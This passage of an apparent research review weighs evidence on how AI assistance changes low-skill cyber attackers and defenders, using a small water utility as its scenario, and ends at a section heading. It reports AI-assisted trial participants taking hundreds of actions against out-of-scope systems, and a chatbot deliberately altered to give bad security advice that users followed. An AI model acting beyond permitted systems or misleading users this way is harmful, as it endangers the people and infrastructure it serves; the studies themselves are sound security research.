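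Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not, across 36 challenges in a three-day competition in November 2025. At least one challenge was solved by 87 of the AI teams and 441 of the other teams. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the other teams' rate, then averaged these ratios. The average was 3.2 overall and 1.69 among the top 5 percent of teams.

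These figures are much weaker evidence than their size suggests. The teams were not randomly assigned, so the 3.2 figure includes any difference in skill or motivation as well as any effect of AI. Hack The Box also grouped teams by their results in the competition, not by prior skill. If it took the top 5 percent of each group, its elite AI results depend on six teams. The company also has a commercial interest, since its report advises employers to spend more on training.

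| Study | Measure | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Speed of those who finished | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Wan and colleagues | Phases completed | +22% | −6% |
| Hack The Box | Solve rate, AI teams against human teams | 3.2 times (all teams) | 1.69 times (top 5%) |
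| Hack The Box | Speed of those who solved a challenge | 12.5% slower (lower-performing teams) | 4.1 times as fast (top 5%) |

All three sources suggest that AI increases how much people complete by more when they are less skilled, but RAND's and Hack The Box's results differ on speed. In RAND's trial, novices sped up more than technical participants, though this result was not statistically significant either. In the Hack The Box competition, the best teams seemed to speed up enormously while weaker ones slowed down. The result for the weaker teams comes from a press release in which Hack The Box attributed the slowdown to unproductive loops and poor oversight of the AI.

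Lower-ranked teams with AI solved more challenges than those without, so the solve rates do not support IT Brief New Zealand's headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The headline was based on the slowdown, which may be partly an illusion because the speed figures leave out every team that failed.

Suppose ten teams each solve a challenge in two hours without AI. With AI, those ten teams each take one hour, and ten weaker teams that would have failed without it each finish in five. The average time among teams that finish rises from two hours to three, even though AI slowed nobody down. RAND's speed figures also cover only the people who finished, so the same effect could distort them.

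Whether AI teams were faster than human teams overall depends on how speed is calculated. Hack The Box compared median times on each challenge and found AI teams 43 percent faster among all teams that solved at least one challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average.

The apparent agreement on completion is also uncertain, because RAND measured gains in percentage points while Hack The Box used ratios, and the two measures can rank the same results differently. On the competition's "very easy" challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6 percent and human teams 19.1 percent. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1 and 5.9 percent. The ratio therefore rises from about 2.2 to 3.4, but the gap shrinks from 23.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Elite teams could likewise have the smaller ratio and still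 gain more percentage points.

Che and colleagues studied only novices and found some support for the common view. Among people who attempted tasks both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided results, some of this improvement could be due to chance, because the bottom group would include people who had a bad day and would have improved anyway. The best performers also had less room to improve.

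Together, these studies make it more likely than not that chatbots and early agents helped weaker attackers more, relative to what they could do alone, but none of them establishes this. With a later agent that solves all of RAND's challenges, a novice and an expert would both succeed, leaving almost no gap between them. On a task as open-ended as the one Yu and colleagues set, users' results could still differ considerably. Yu and colleagues cite research by Tang and colleagues on a live hacking competition, which found that both security expertise and skill with AI affected how well people worked with it.

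Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a later review, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 competition for companies had registered AI agents. The company notes that this does not prove the agents made the teams better, since the strongest teams may have been the quickest to adopt them.

The water utility should worry about whether novices can break in, not how far they trail experts. AI could widen that gap by helping experts more than novices and still make novices good enough to break in.

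### No study had a human defender

None of these studies had a human defender trying to stop the attackers. The closest substitute was an automatic web traffic filter in Yu and colleagues' network, and all 40 participants still gained a foothold in the outer network. The results therefore describe attacks on systems that nobody is watching, which is the utility's situation on most days.

A defender might hinder attackers with AI more than those without it. Yu and colleagues counted 505 actions against systems that participants had no permission to touch in the group with AI, and 8 in the group without. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but 15 of the 20 people with AI took at least one such action, compared with 2 of the 20 without. If defenders noticed that extra activity, trials without defenders would overstate how much AI helps an attacker.

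Greater speed could have the opposite effect. In a test with no defender, a one-hour attack counts the same as an eight-hour attack if both finish within the time limit. The difference wouldn't matter against the clerk either on a day when nobody was looking. But if an alarm went to a vendor who could disconnect the pumps from the internet within two hours, only the one-hour attack would succeed.

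## What small operators can do in their own defence

Whether anybody disconnects the pumps within two hours depends on who looks after them, how soon that person notices the alarm and whether they can act without asking someone else. A trial that includes both attackers and defenders therefore needs a defender who behaves like a real clerk. Surveys describe such staff fairly well. Experiments on warnings, configuration and training have had mostly discouraging results, and many of them involved organisations larger than a rural utility or people more skilled than its staff.

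### Who looks after security

The best recent figures come from the UK's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out for DSIT and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, seeking out the person most responsible for security in each. In small businesses, this was most often a general office manager (26 percent). In micro businesses, the smallest category, only 3 percent of these people had a specific IT role, so the water utility's clerk is a fairly ordinary case.

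| Share of British businesses that | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Gave staff any security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a continuity plan that covers cyber attacks | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |

Most businesses, counting all sizes, have basic protections such as up-to-date malware protection (81 percent) and cloud backups (74 percent). But only 47 percent use a second login check, and only 34 percent have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, though some firms without such a policy will have computers that update themselves. A backup of office files may be little use to a utility that has lost the settings on its pump controllers.

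All these answers are self-reported, and respondents did not always know. Although Ipsos spoke to the person in charge of security, 22 percent of businesses could not say whether they had any insurance against cyber attacks.

Most businesses have come across official advice, but few go looking for it. When Ipsos asked businesses where they looked for guidance, 27 percent mentioned outside consultants or IT providers and 1 percent named the NCSC. When prompted, 58 percent recalled at least one piece of government guidance, but 46 percent of those had done nothing in response. This supports using a helpline as the clerk's baseline without AI, since it is more realistic than a stack of government manuals.

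British businesses are an imperfect stand-in for American water utilities. DSIT and the Home Office group utilities with manufacturers and other producers, and 43 percent of that group seek outside guidance, compared with 44 percent of all businesses. American utilities may be worse off. According to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, more than 97 percent of the country's 156,000 public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many have hardly any IT staff. Some participants in the Institute's training described themselves as "the only employee".

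### What happens after a warning

A clerk who doesn't know that a control panel is open to the internet can't do anything about it. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested whether notifying people helps. They searched the internet for systems with security problems, including industrial control equipment that outsiders could reach, and emailed the people responsible. A control group received no message.

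The most effective emails went directly to the network's registered contact and explained the problem in detail. After two weeks, contacts who received one about industrial equipment were three times as likely as the control group to have fixed at least one system. But even in the experiment's best result, only 18 percent of contacts fixed anything. Most of those who acted did so within days, and a second email a month later made no difference. Reporting the problems to the US government's response team had no detectable effect either, possibly because the team never passed the reports on.

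Delivery is a large part of the problem. In another experiment in 2016, covering 44,790 vulnerable websites, researchers sent 35,832 reports and could confirm that they had reached someone in only 5.8 percent of cases. When a site's owner read the report, the site was fixed about 40 percent of the time. Even that may be optimistic, because people who open such a report are probably more conscientious than those who ignore it.

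Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues followed up on more than 24,000 domains in *Didn't You Hear Me?* to find out why warnings achieve so little. Nearly a decade after the first experiments, *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contact details for so many organisations as a challenge. A trial that hands the clerk a warning and watches them read it would skip delivery, where most real warnings fail.

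Warnings work better when the sender is well known and the damage is already visible. When Google notified website owners directly that intruders had taken over their sites, more than 75 percent cleaned them up. Those owners had a strong incentive, because browsers and search results were warning visitors away. A utility with a weak password has no such incentive, because its pumps still work normally.

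In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a way to create that incentive by quarantining a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. This could suit an office computer, but at the water utility it might cut off remote monitoring, which is what the attacker in the scenario wants.

### How well people configure security

Someone who decides to fix a problem may still get it wrong. In *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017) asked 28 people to act as the administrator of a small or medium-sized company. Each had two hours to set up HTTPS, the encryption that protects traffic between a website and its visitors. Four never got a valid set-up working. On a standard grading scale, 15 earned a B and only four earned an A, although a percentage elsewhere in the paper implies that six earned an A.

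The participants were university students who had completed several security courses and scored highest on an entry quiz, and 17 of them had experience as system administrators. An office manager would almost certainly do worse on the same task, so the result is an upper limit for non-specialists working without AI. That limit applies only to jobs as fiddly as this one, since changing a password or switching on automatic updates is much easier.

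Most participants searched many websites for instructions, often switching tutorials when the first one's method didn't work on their system. Two people protected their encryption keys with the passwords "abc123" and "pass". They may have been more careless with an imaginary company than with a real one, and a clerk in a simulated water utility could behave the same way.

### What training changes

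Employers usually respond to such failings with training. In one of the largest tests of such training, the security team at UC San Diego Health, a big hospital system in California, sent staff simulated phishing emails for eight months in 2023. Phishing means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 employees.

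The hospital had randomly assigned them to five groups. Anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, except in the control group, where they saw only an error message.

Trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

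More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between clicking and how recently someone had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course.

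Training may even make people more likely to fall for phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an earlier trial at a large company, where half of the participants saw a training page after they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

Neither employer was a small operator, and staff at a tiny utility might behave differently. Still, the ten-second sessions are a useful warning for anyone designing a trial. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching will probably read the whole page, so a laboratory trial could make training, or a chatbot's advice, look better than it is.

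### The coaching study

A human coach might get people to finish training they would otherwise abandon. Ann Cleaveland, who runs a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, relies partly on this idea. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) cites a finding that water utilities with a coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme.

The Cyber Readiness Institute ran a pilot, sponsored by Microsoft, in which one employee at each utility worked through free lessons on passwords, updates, phishing and file storage, then wrote a plan for dealing with an attack. The Institute expected this to take about an hour a week for six weeks. It reports that 76.7 percent of utilities with a coach completed the programme, compared with 23.3 percent of those without.

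The Institute offered every utility a free coach rather than assigning coaches at random, and 12 of the 72 utilities that started declined. Those 12 may have been unusually short of time, or they may have already known most of the material.

A worse problem is that the percentages don't fit the Cyber Readiness Institute's own counts. If 76.7 percent of 60 coached utilities and 23.3 percent of 12 uncoached ones had finished, there would have been about 49 finishers, but the Institute counts 43. The two percentages also add up to exactly 100 and match 33 and 10 out of 43.

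They may therefore be shares of the finishers rather than completion rates. In that case, 33 of the 60 coached utilities finished (55 percent) and 10 of the 12 uncoached ones did (83 percent), which would reverse the finding. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but nobody should put the threefold figure into a model until the Institute explains it.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* offers a second comparison, in which a pilot with coaches had a completion rate of 72 percent and two without them had rates of 11 and 41 percent. This is also weak evidence, because different pilots can attract different organisations, but coaching may well help. One participant said she finished only because she felt accountable to her coach. Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) announced that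 the programme had become permanent because the pilot succeeded.

The pilot is better evidence of how little time utilities have. Of the 113 that expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished. Many took much longer than six weeks, perhaps because some could spare only an hour every other week or once a month. Several people stopped 84 percent of the way through, apparently because a lesson there was titled "Congratulations". Finishing the programme also doesn't mean that a utility has closed its exposed login page, and nobody seems to have checked whether any did.

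### Are free tools enough?

Cleaveland argues that free tools and AI credits "alone are insufficient" because the problem is more about people than technology. A food bank or a rural utility won't have time to train and deploy its own defensive AI agents, so she wants more volunteers, regional support centres and advisers who visit in person. She chairs a consortium of university clinics that provide this kind of help, so she is not neutral.

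The Institute's survey of people it had trained supports the argument even without the threefold figure. More than 90 percent of the 57 respondents agreed that they understood the basics better after the training. When asked what might still stop them from acting, they cited a lack of security staff in 26 answers, a lack of money in 24 and a lack of guidance in 13. These people had made time for the training, so other utilities are probably under even more pressure.

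The opposing view is that the clerk shouldn't need to be good at security. Manufacturers could ship equipment with safe settings, and a specialist company could look after the rest. Krombholz and colleagues concluded from their experiment that web servers should have stronger security by default. Free services have since automated much of the task that participants in the experiment struggled with. Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues call this approach "usable security done right" in *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot*.

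The experiment on 44,790 websites gives this view some support. Most of the sites ran WordPress, a program for building websites, and its developers had already released updates that fixed the flaws. About a month later, 23.3 percent of the WordPress sites in the control group were no longer vulnerable, even though nobody had contacted their owners. Among sites that had received a warning, the figure was only two or three percentage points higher. In a smaller set of sites, whose flaws had no ready-made fix, only 2.2 percent of the control group were no longer vulnerable. The two sets of sites differed in other ways, but the availability of an update seems to have mattered more than the emailed warnings.

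One fix by a service provider can also protect many customers. In another warning campaign, about a flaw in the servers that translate website names into addresses, operators fixed about 54 percent of the vulnerable servers. This protected 98 percent of the vulnerable website names, presumably because those operators managed most of the names.

When many organisations rely on the same provider, its failure can disrupt all of them at once. Cleaveland describes a ransomware attack in May 2026 on Canvas, a service that schools and universities use to run their courses. It disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions. In one survey, 64 percent of small British businesses already had an outside provider. The survey does not show what these providers do, which could be anything from constant monitoring to an annual visit.

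The two sides are closer than they appear, since Cleaveland also wants shared services to monitor many small organisations. Better defaults would probably do more than any amount of training to fix the weak remote login in the water scenario, but they would help less with old controllers that are already installed. Somebody on site also has to notice that the pumps are behaving oddly, call the right person and run the pumps by hand, and no provider can do all of that remotely.

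### Four limits on what a defender can do

Operators often leave security problems unfixed for reasons other than ignorance. Of the 57 people who filled in a questionnaire after Li and colleagues emailed them, 46 percent already knew about the problem, but only 16 percent had tried to fix it.

The person defending a small operator may lack knowledge, time, authority or money. A lack of authority is the easiest to overlook. The chief executive of one small British business told Ipsos that the IT provider "has the final say in control". Only one person left Li and colleagues a comment about industrial equipment, and that person suggested the researchers contact the vendors instead. Researchers running a trial could tell the four limits apart by watching where the defender gets stuck, then relaxing one limit at a time.

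| Limit | How it would show in a trial | What to change to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The clerk reads the warning and does nothing, or changes the wrong setting | Supply correct written instructions |
| Time | The clerk never opens the warning, or starts the right fix and leaves it unfinished | Allow a second afternoon |
| Authority | The clerk identifies the right fix, then waits for the vendor | Let the clerk make the change directly |
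| Money | The clerk picks a cheaper and weaker fix, or puts off the purchase | Provide a budget |

Relaxing one limit may have no effect if another still applies. If a clerk doesn't know what to do and only the vendor has the password, giving the clerk just instructions or just the password won't help. Researchers who tested the two changes only separately could wrongly conclude that neither knowledge nor authority mattered, so they should also test some changes together.

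These limits affect how much a trial can reveal about AI. A chatbot mostly supplies knowledge and may save some time. It can't approve a purchase or make a slow vendor act, though it can help the clerk write a firmer email. Many laboratory studies would by default give each participant a free afternoon, full control of the system and nothing to pay for. Knowledge would then be the only limit, and the trial would probably overstate how much AI helps real defenders.

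### A typical low-skill defender

The profile below is for the water utility, but most of it would also suit a small clinic or school. It combines British survey data with American evidence on water utilities, and some entries are assumptions.

| Feature | Entry for the study | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Office manager or operations clerk with no IT qualification | Most common role in small British businesses |
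| Training | None in the past year | True of 67 percent of small British businesses |
| Time | One afternoon a week for all the computers, with about an hour of it for security | Afternoon assumed; the hour is what the Cyber Readiness Institute asked for, and some utilities managed less |
| Outside help | An IT provider or equipment vendor, by phone | 64 percent of small British businesses have a security provider |
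| Authority | Can update office computers but needs the vendor to change the pump controls | Assumed, in line with the comments about providers and vendors |
| Money | Nothing to spend without the manager's approval | Approval rule assumed; utilities often cite lack of funds |
| Existing protection | Malware protection and cloud backups, but no second login check or deadline for updates | Majority answers among all British businesses |
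| Plan for an attack | None in writing | Only 25 percent of British businesses have a formal response plan |
| Response to an emailed warning | Usually none, otherwise within a few days | Li and colleagues |

The last entry describes behaviour to expect, so researchers should use it to check whether their participants are realistic and should not instruct anyone to ignore warnings. If nearly every clerk in the control group fixes the problem on the first afternoon, the participants are too skilled or too attentive, or the task is too easy.

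Few real people would match every row, because answers that are common individually may be rare in combination. Researchers could keep the job and the hours fixed and vary the outside help, since more than a third of small businesses have no security provider. They would also need to decide how quickly the provider responds. The surveys don't cover this, so they could ask a few vendors how long they usually take.

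## What AI assistance does for non-expert defenders

A chatbot answers the clerk at once, while a vendor may take days to call back. In the best trials so far, inexperienced people answered security questions more accurately with AI. Microsoft ran those trials on its own products. The trials had no attacker and measured correct answers rather than the attacker's chance of success, so their results can't be used as the defender uplift in the net uplift formula.

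### Microsoft's trials

The first two trials tested Security Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's security software. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave all participants the standard software and a random half the assistant as well. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud. They answered multiple-choice questions about what the attacker had done and how to respond, and wrote a summary of the incident.

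Later trials covered other tasks. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, had people diagnose failed logins and faulty devices. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent that suggests changes to the rules on who may log in. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by staff.

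| Trial | Participants | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, 2023 | 149 people with basic IT skills | 7.15 of 15 | 9.67 of 15 (+35%) | 26% less time |
| Professionals, 2023–2024 | 147 security analysts | 9.07 of 15 | 9.74 of 15 (+7%) | 23% less time |
| IT administrators, 2024 | 181 freelancers | 5.18 of 11 | 6.97 of 11 (+34.53%) | 30% less time |
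| Login-rule agent, 2025 | 162 administrators, mostly experienced | 1.80 of 4 | 2.66 of 4 (+48%) | 43% less time |
| Phishing agent, 2025 | 167 security analysts | 0.53 of 1 | 0.93 of 1 (+77%, adjusted for experience) | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute |

The time savings are estimates of how much longer the control group would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Novices in the control group actually finished only five minutes later, partly because many gave up.

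Novices with Copilot outscored professionals without it, but this may not mean that Copilot gives novices the skill of a professional. On the questions about how to respond, novices with Copilot averaged 3.87 out of 5, while professionals with Copilot averaged only 2.97. Professionals are unlikely to know less about this than novices, so participants may have scored higher by accepting Copilot's answer, or the test may have changed between the two rounds.

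Edelman and colleagues admit that their tasks closely matched what Copilot can do, and ask whether it is as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". The incident summary task had a similar weakness, because novices with Copilot could paste in its own summary. They included 10.6 of 15 key facts, compared with 5.9 in the control group. An AI model marked the summaries, and the researchers had not told it to look for invented claims. Edelman's slides from May 2024, *Selected Copilot Experiments*, put the novices' accuracy gain at 44 percent, apparently using a figure that the white paper had already revised to 35 percent.

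The trial with IT administrators is closer to the clerk's job, because it simulated a small organisation and 93 of the 181 participants had at most a year's experience of managing devices. Most of the gain came from written answers, where people with Copilot reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts as the control group. Four multiple-choice questions mostly tested what particular settings would do, which a clerk needs to know before changing one. On these, the Copilot group averaged 2.01 correct answers and the control group 1.80, a difference that was not statistically significant.

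A quarter of the control group said they had used some other AI tool, usually ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured what Copilot adds to people's usual tools, and probably understates the effect of having AI compared with having none. Less experienced people seemed to gain more accuracy, but that difference was not significant either.

One task in the 2025 trial of the login-rule agent was to find the basic protections an organisation lacked, which matters a great deal to small operators. Participants had a complete list of recommended protections to check against. Bono and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1, deducting points for both missed gaps and false alarms. The agent raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.46, the largest proportional gain in the trial, but 0.46 is still poor for mostly experienced people using a tool made for the job.

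Microsoft's *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) uses records of real work at more than 150 customer organisations and also finds gains. Because the tool wasn't assigned at random, the records don't establish that it caused the gains.

### Faster, more confident and still wrong

In the phishing trial, each analyst sorted 25 emails, and one group could see the agent's verdict and reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts with plausible explanations. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the control group on the same kind of email.

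The agent misled the analysts mainly when it reported that nothing was wrong. They did not trust it blindly, since when it wrongly flagged a harmless email, they were about as likely as the control group to make the same mistake. A clerk who has only one afternoon a week for this work has even more reason to welcome a report that nothing is wrong.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts rarely overrule it and checking them takes time. Skipping that check accounts for most of the speed gain, but it also means that nobody catches the threats the agent misses. With an agent that detects 80 percent of malicious emails, analysts would find 70 percent of them under this arrangement, compared with 79 percent for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that no protection is lost. The headline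 gain of 6.5 times also assumes a perfect agent, based on a sample with only 11 malicious emails. Under Bono's most pessimistic assumptions, the gain falls to about 3 times.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who did not work in security to set up a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. After three tasks, the researchers secretly switched the chatbot to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a very short password or turning off the screen lock. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. One participant had no experience of firewalls and "little confidence" in the instructions, but carried them out anyway.

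The experiment was small, had no group without a chatbot, and cut participants off from the internet, so they couldn't check what they read. A sabotaged chatbot is also much worse than an ordinary one. But the version that was supposed to be good also made some mistakes, and participants often accepted them.

Lit and colleagues noticed that people lost trust in the chatbot when a button wasn't where it said, and trusted it more readily when its directions matched the screen. A chatbot can describe the menus correctly and still recommend the wrong setting, so trust gained this way helps explain how AI can make someone faster and more confident even when the fix is wrong.

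Suppose the clerk asks how to secure the utility's remote access. The chatbot gives accurate instructions for changing the password on the office router, and the job takes ten minutes instead of an afternoon. But the pump controls have a separate login, which still has a weak password. The clerk thinks the problem is solved and stops looking. The pumps run normally despite the weak password, so the clerk has no reason to suspect a mistake.

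A chatbot could easily give that answer. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) warns that AI models may recommend widely known protections over those that best suit a particular system. It also finds that the models make worse decisions when given only a free-form description instead of a structured map of the possible attacks. A clerk would almost certainly give the chatbot a free-form description.

People are also poor judges of how much AI has helped them. Microsoft's novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the two groups' times differed by only five. They also felt less inadequate, rating the feeling 32 out of 100, against 52 in the control group. Some of this confidence was justified, because they answered more questions correctly. But a clerk's own report that the chatbot helped is weak evidence that the utility is safer.

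### Patches and shared mistakes

When software developers use AI to fix a security flaw, it can write a patch that looks right but leaves the flaw in place. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call this a "fake fix" and plan to count such fixes using tests that developers can't see while they work. Their paper is mainly a plan for a trial with 60 freelance developers. Its only results come from a pilot with eight PhD students, who used GPT-4o mini, a rather old model.

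Participants in the pilot produced no fake fixes in 16 attempts with AI and two in 16 without it. Biolo and colleagues had expected more fake fixes with AI, but the numbers are far too small to support a conclusion. Participants produced eight genuine fixes with AI and seven without. They said they understood little about the systems and trusted the AI's output with little checking.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Asare and colleagues found that AI improved security on the harder of two problems. These findings matter more for the company that makes the pump controls than for the clerk, who will never edit the controls' code.

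AI assistance could also lead many defenders to make the same mistake. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two focus groups of master's students with a background in security, 11 without AI and 10 with it. The group with AI did better on the easier tasks. For example, 88 percent recognised one legitimate email as harmless, compared with 18 percent of the group without AI. The AI group's answers were also more alike, and several of its members got the same hard question wrong.

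Pekaric and colleagues did not randomly assign participants, so the groups may have differed from the start. Their concern about over-reliance is still reasonable, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites similar behaviour in aviation and medicine. If hundreds of small operators take advice from the same chatbot, an attacker who finds a gap in one operator's defences may be able to exploit the same gap in the others.

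### What the trials leave out

Microsoft gave its participants a working tool, a problem to solve and paid time to solve it. In the two trials with administrators, participants could only read the system's settings and records, so nobody had to make a change and deal with its consequences. A small operator may have no licence for the tool, no logs for it to analyse and no permission to change the pump controls. Most importantly, the clerk may see no sign that anything is wrong, and so have no reason to open a chatbot.

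In *SecMate*, Meidan, Haller and colleagues (2026) built a troubleshooting chatbot for small businesses and tested it on 144 engineering students. In one scenario, the mouse pointer had moved by itself and the user wanted to know whether someone had hacked the computer. The chatbot reached the right answer in 50 percent of conversations when it had only the user's description, and in 90.9 percent when it could also read data from the computer.

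The true effect may be somewhat different. The software determined when to fetch the data, and Meidan and colleagues reclassified the conversations in which it never did, so the comparison was no longer fully random. Students were also marked right for identifying the problem, such as the firewall being off, whether or not they fixed it. Still, a chatbot that has only the clerk's description is clearly at a disadvantage, and pump controllers may not produce the same kind of data as an office computer.

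Some invented numbers show how these obstacles shrink the benefit. Suppose a chatbot raises a clerk's chance of choosing the right fix from 40 to 70 percent. If only one clerk in five learns of the problem, and only half of those can make the change, the share of utilities that fix it rises from 4 to 7 percent. That is a gain of 3 points, instead of the 30 that a laboratory study would measure.

### Three kinds of help

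Advice is the cheapest kind of AI help and the easiest to get. A SecMate conversation took about five minutes and cost about $1.50, while a basic request to an IT help desk costs $20 to $30. But advice works only when a person asks for it and acts on it. That may be enough for prevention, because a weak password can go untried for months and the clerk needs to fix it only once. Advice is not much use during an attack, because RAND's AI agent solved each of its challenges in under an hour and the clerk may not look at the computers for another six days.

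An agent that acts on its own could respond while the clerk is away. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one AI defender detected an AI attacker after about 20 minutes, while another, running Claude Opus 4.6, took about two hours on the same network. Two hours could easily be too late. In one of the study's scenarios, the attacker compromised no machines against either defender, mainly because the network's existing protections stopped it at the edge. A utility with an exposed login page can't count on that. The AI defenders also overlooked the same sorts of things that human security teams overlook.

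Someone also has to install such an agent, give it access and decide what it may do. Microsoft's login-rule agent can draft new rules, but an administrator has to approve them. If the clerk is that administrator, the response has to wait for the clerk. An agent that needs no approval could cut off the utility's own remote monitoring, just as a quarantine could.

The third kind of help comes from a vendor, who provides safer default settings, automatic updates or remote monitoring that need little or no work from the clerk. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) describes such a plan by a group called DEF CON Franklin. The group is seeking charitable grants to pay for it, though its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in.

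Vendor protection seems the most likely of the three to match attackers who use agents, because it works at a similar scale. An attacker can use one agent against hundreds of utilities, and a monitoring company could use agents to watch hundreds of them, with experts checking the agents' work. No trial has tested this on small operators, and old controllers would remain a weak point.

### Who gets early access to strong models

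In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its AI model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they used it to search their own software for security flaws and had found more than 10,000 by June, when Anthropic expanded the scheme. BT, a large telecoms provider, was the first British company to confirm that it had joined (*BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing*, Computer Weekly, 2026). A rural utility could not use the model this way, because it has no software of its own to search and no staff to do the work.

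Small operators could still benefit indirectly if the companies that make their software find and fix its flaws. But THE Journal's *With AI, Cybersecurity Focus Shifts from Finding Flaws to Fixing Them* (2026) describes a growing view among security professionals that the hard part is now fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. The clerk's utility would be among the last to install an update, and searching code for flaws won't change the weak password on its pump controls.

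Through another programme, Anthropic invited American states and other public agencies to join a group of up to 100 members and offered states $100,000 in credits to try Mythos, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). A state could use its credits to help small utilities, but there seem to be no published figures on how many small operators either programme has reached. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that the company was moving beyond just giving defenders access to its models. That fits Cleaveland's argument that free tools and AI credits are not enough by themselves.

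The clearest attempt to reach small operators comes from other companies. In October 2026, after intruders had breached more than 100 American water utilities, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute announced a $10 million programme for up to 500 utilities (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). Dragos will supply tools that show each utility which devices are on its network and how to deal with their weaknesses. Accenture will install and configure the tools, and SANS will train the staff.

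The programme would remove several obstacles the trials left out, since the clerk would get the tool, the data and someone to set it up. The budget works out at about $20,000 per utility. But the programme also covers electricity and gas, and even if all 500 places went to water systems, it would reach only about 0.3 percent of the 156,000 in the United States.

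## Choosing participants and assigning access to AI

In a trial with both a clerk and an attacker, researchers have to decide who counts as a novice on each side and what AI each person gets. These decisions can matter as much as the AI model. Two biology trials published in 2026 gave novices similar models but reached very different results, probably in large part because their designs differed.

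### The order of work

For the water utility, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Define.** Turn "low-skill" into criteria that another team could check, such as no courses or paid work in offensive security for attackers and no IT or security qualification for clerks.
2. **Screen.** Give candidates a questionnaire and a short practical test.
3. **Recruit.** Offer places to those who qualify, and record how many decline and why.
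4. **Assign.** Have a computer draw who gets AI, separately for attackers and clerks.
5. **Train.** Show everyone how the simulated network works.
6. **Run.** Log what both sides do, and don't tell the people who score the results who had AI.

Candidates should give consent before screening, because the questionnaire and test collect personal data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, followed this order in one of its hacking studies.

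Any general lesson in using AI should come before participants are randomly assigned to groups. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave all participants, including the control group, the same four-hour lesson before anyone knew who would have AI, so nobody could skip it out of disappointment with their assignment. An independent statistician ran the randomization, and the research staff could not see the list of assignments.

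For studies with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends grouping participants by skill and experience with AI, then randomly assigning access to AI in small blocks within each group. Otherwise, most of the best-prepared participants could get AI access by chance.

### Screening for a lack of skill

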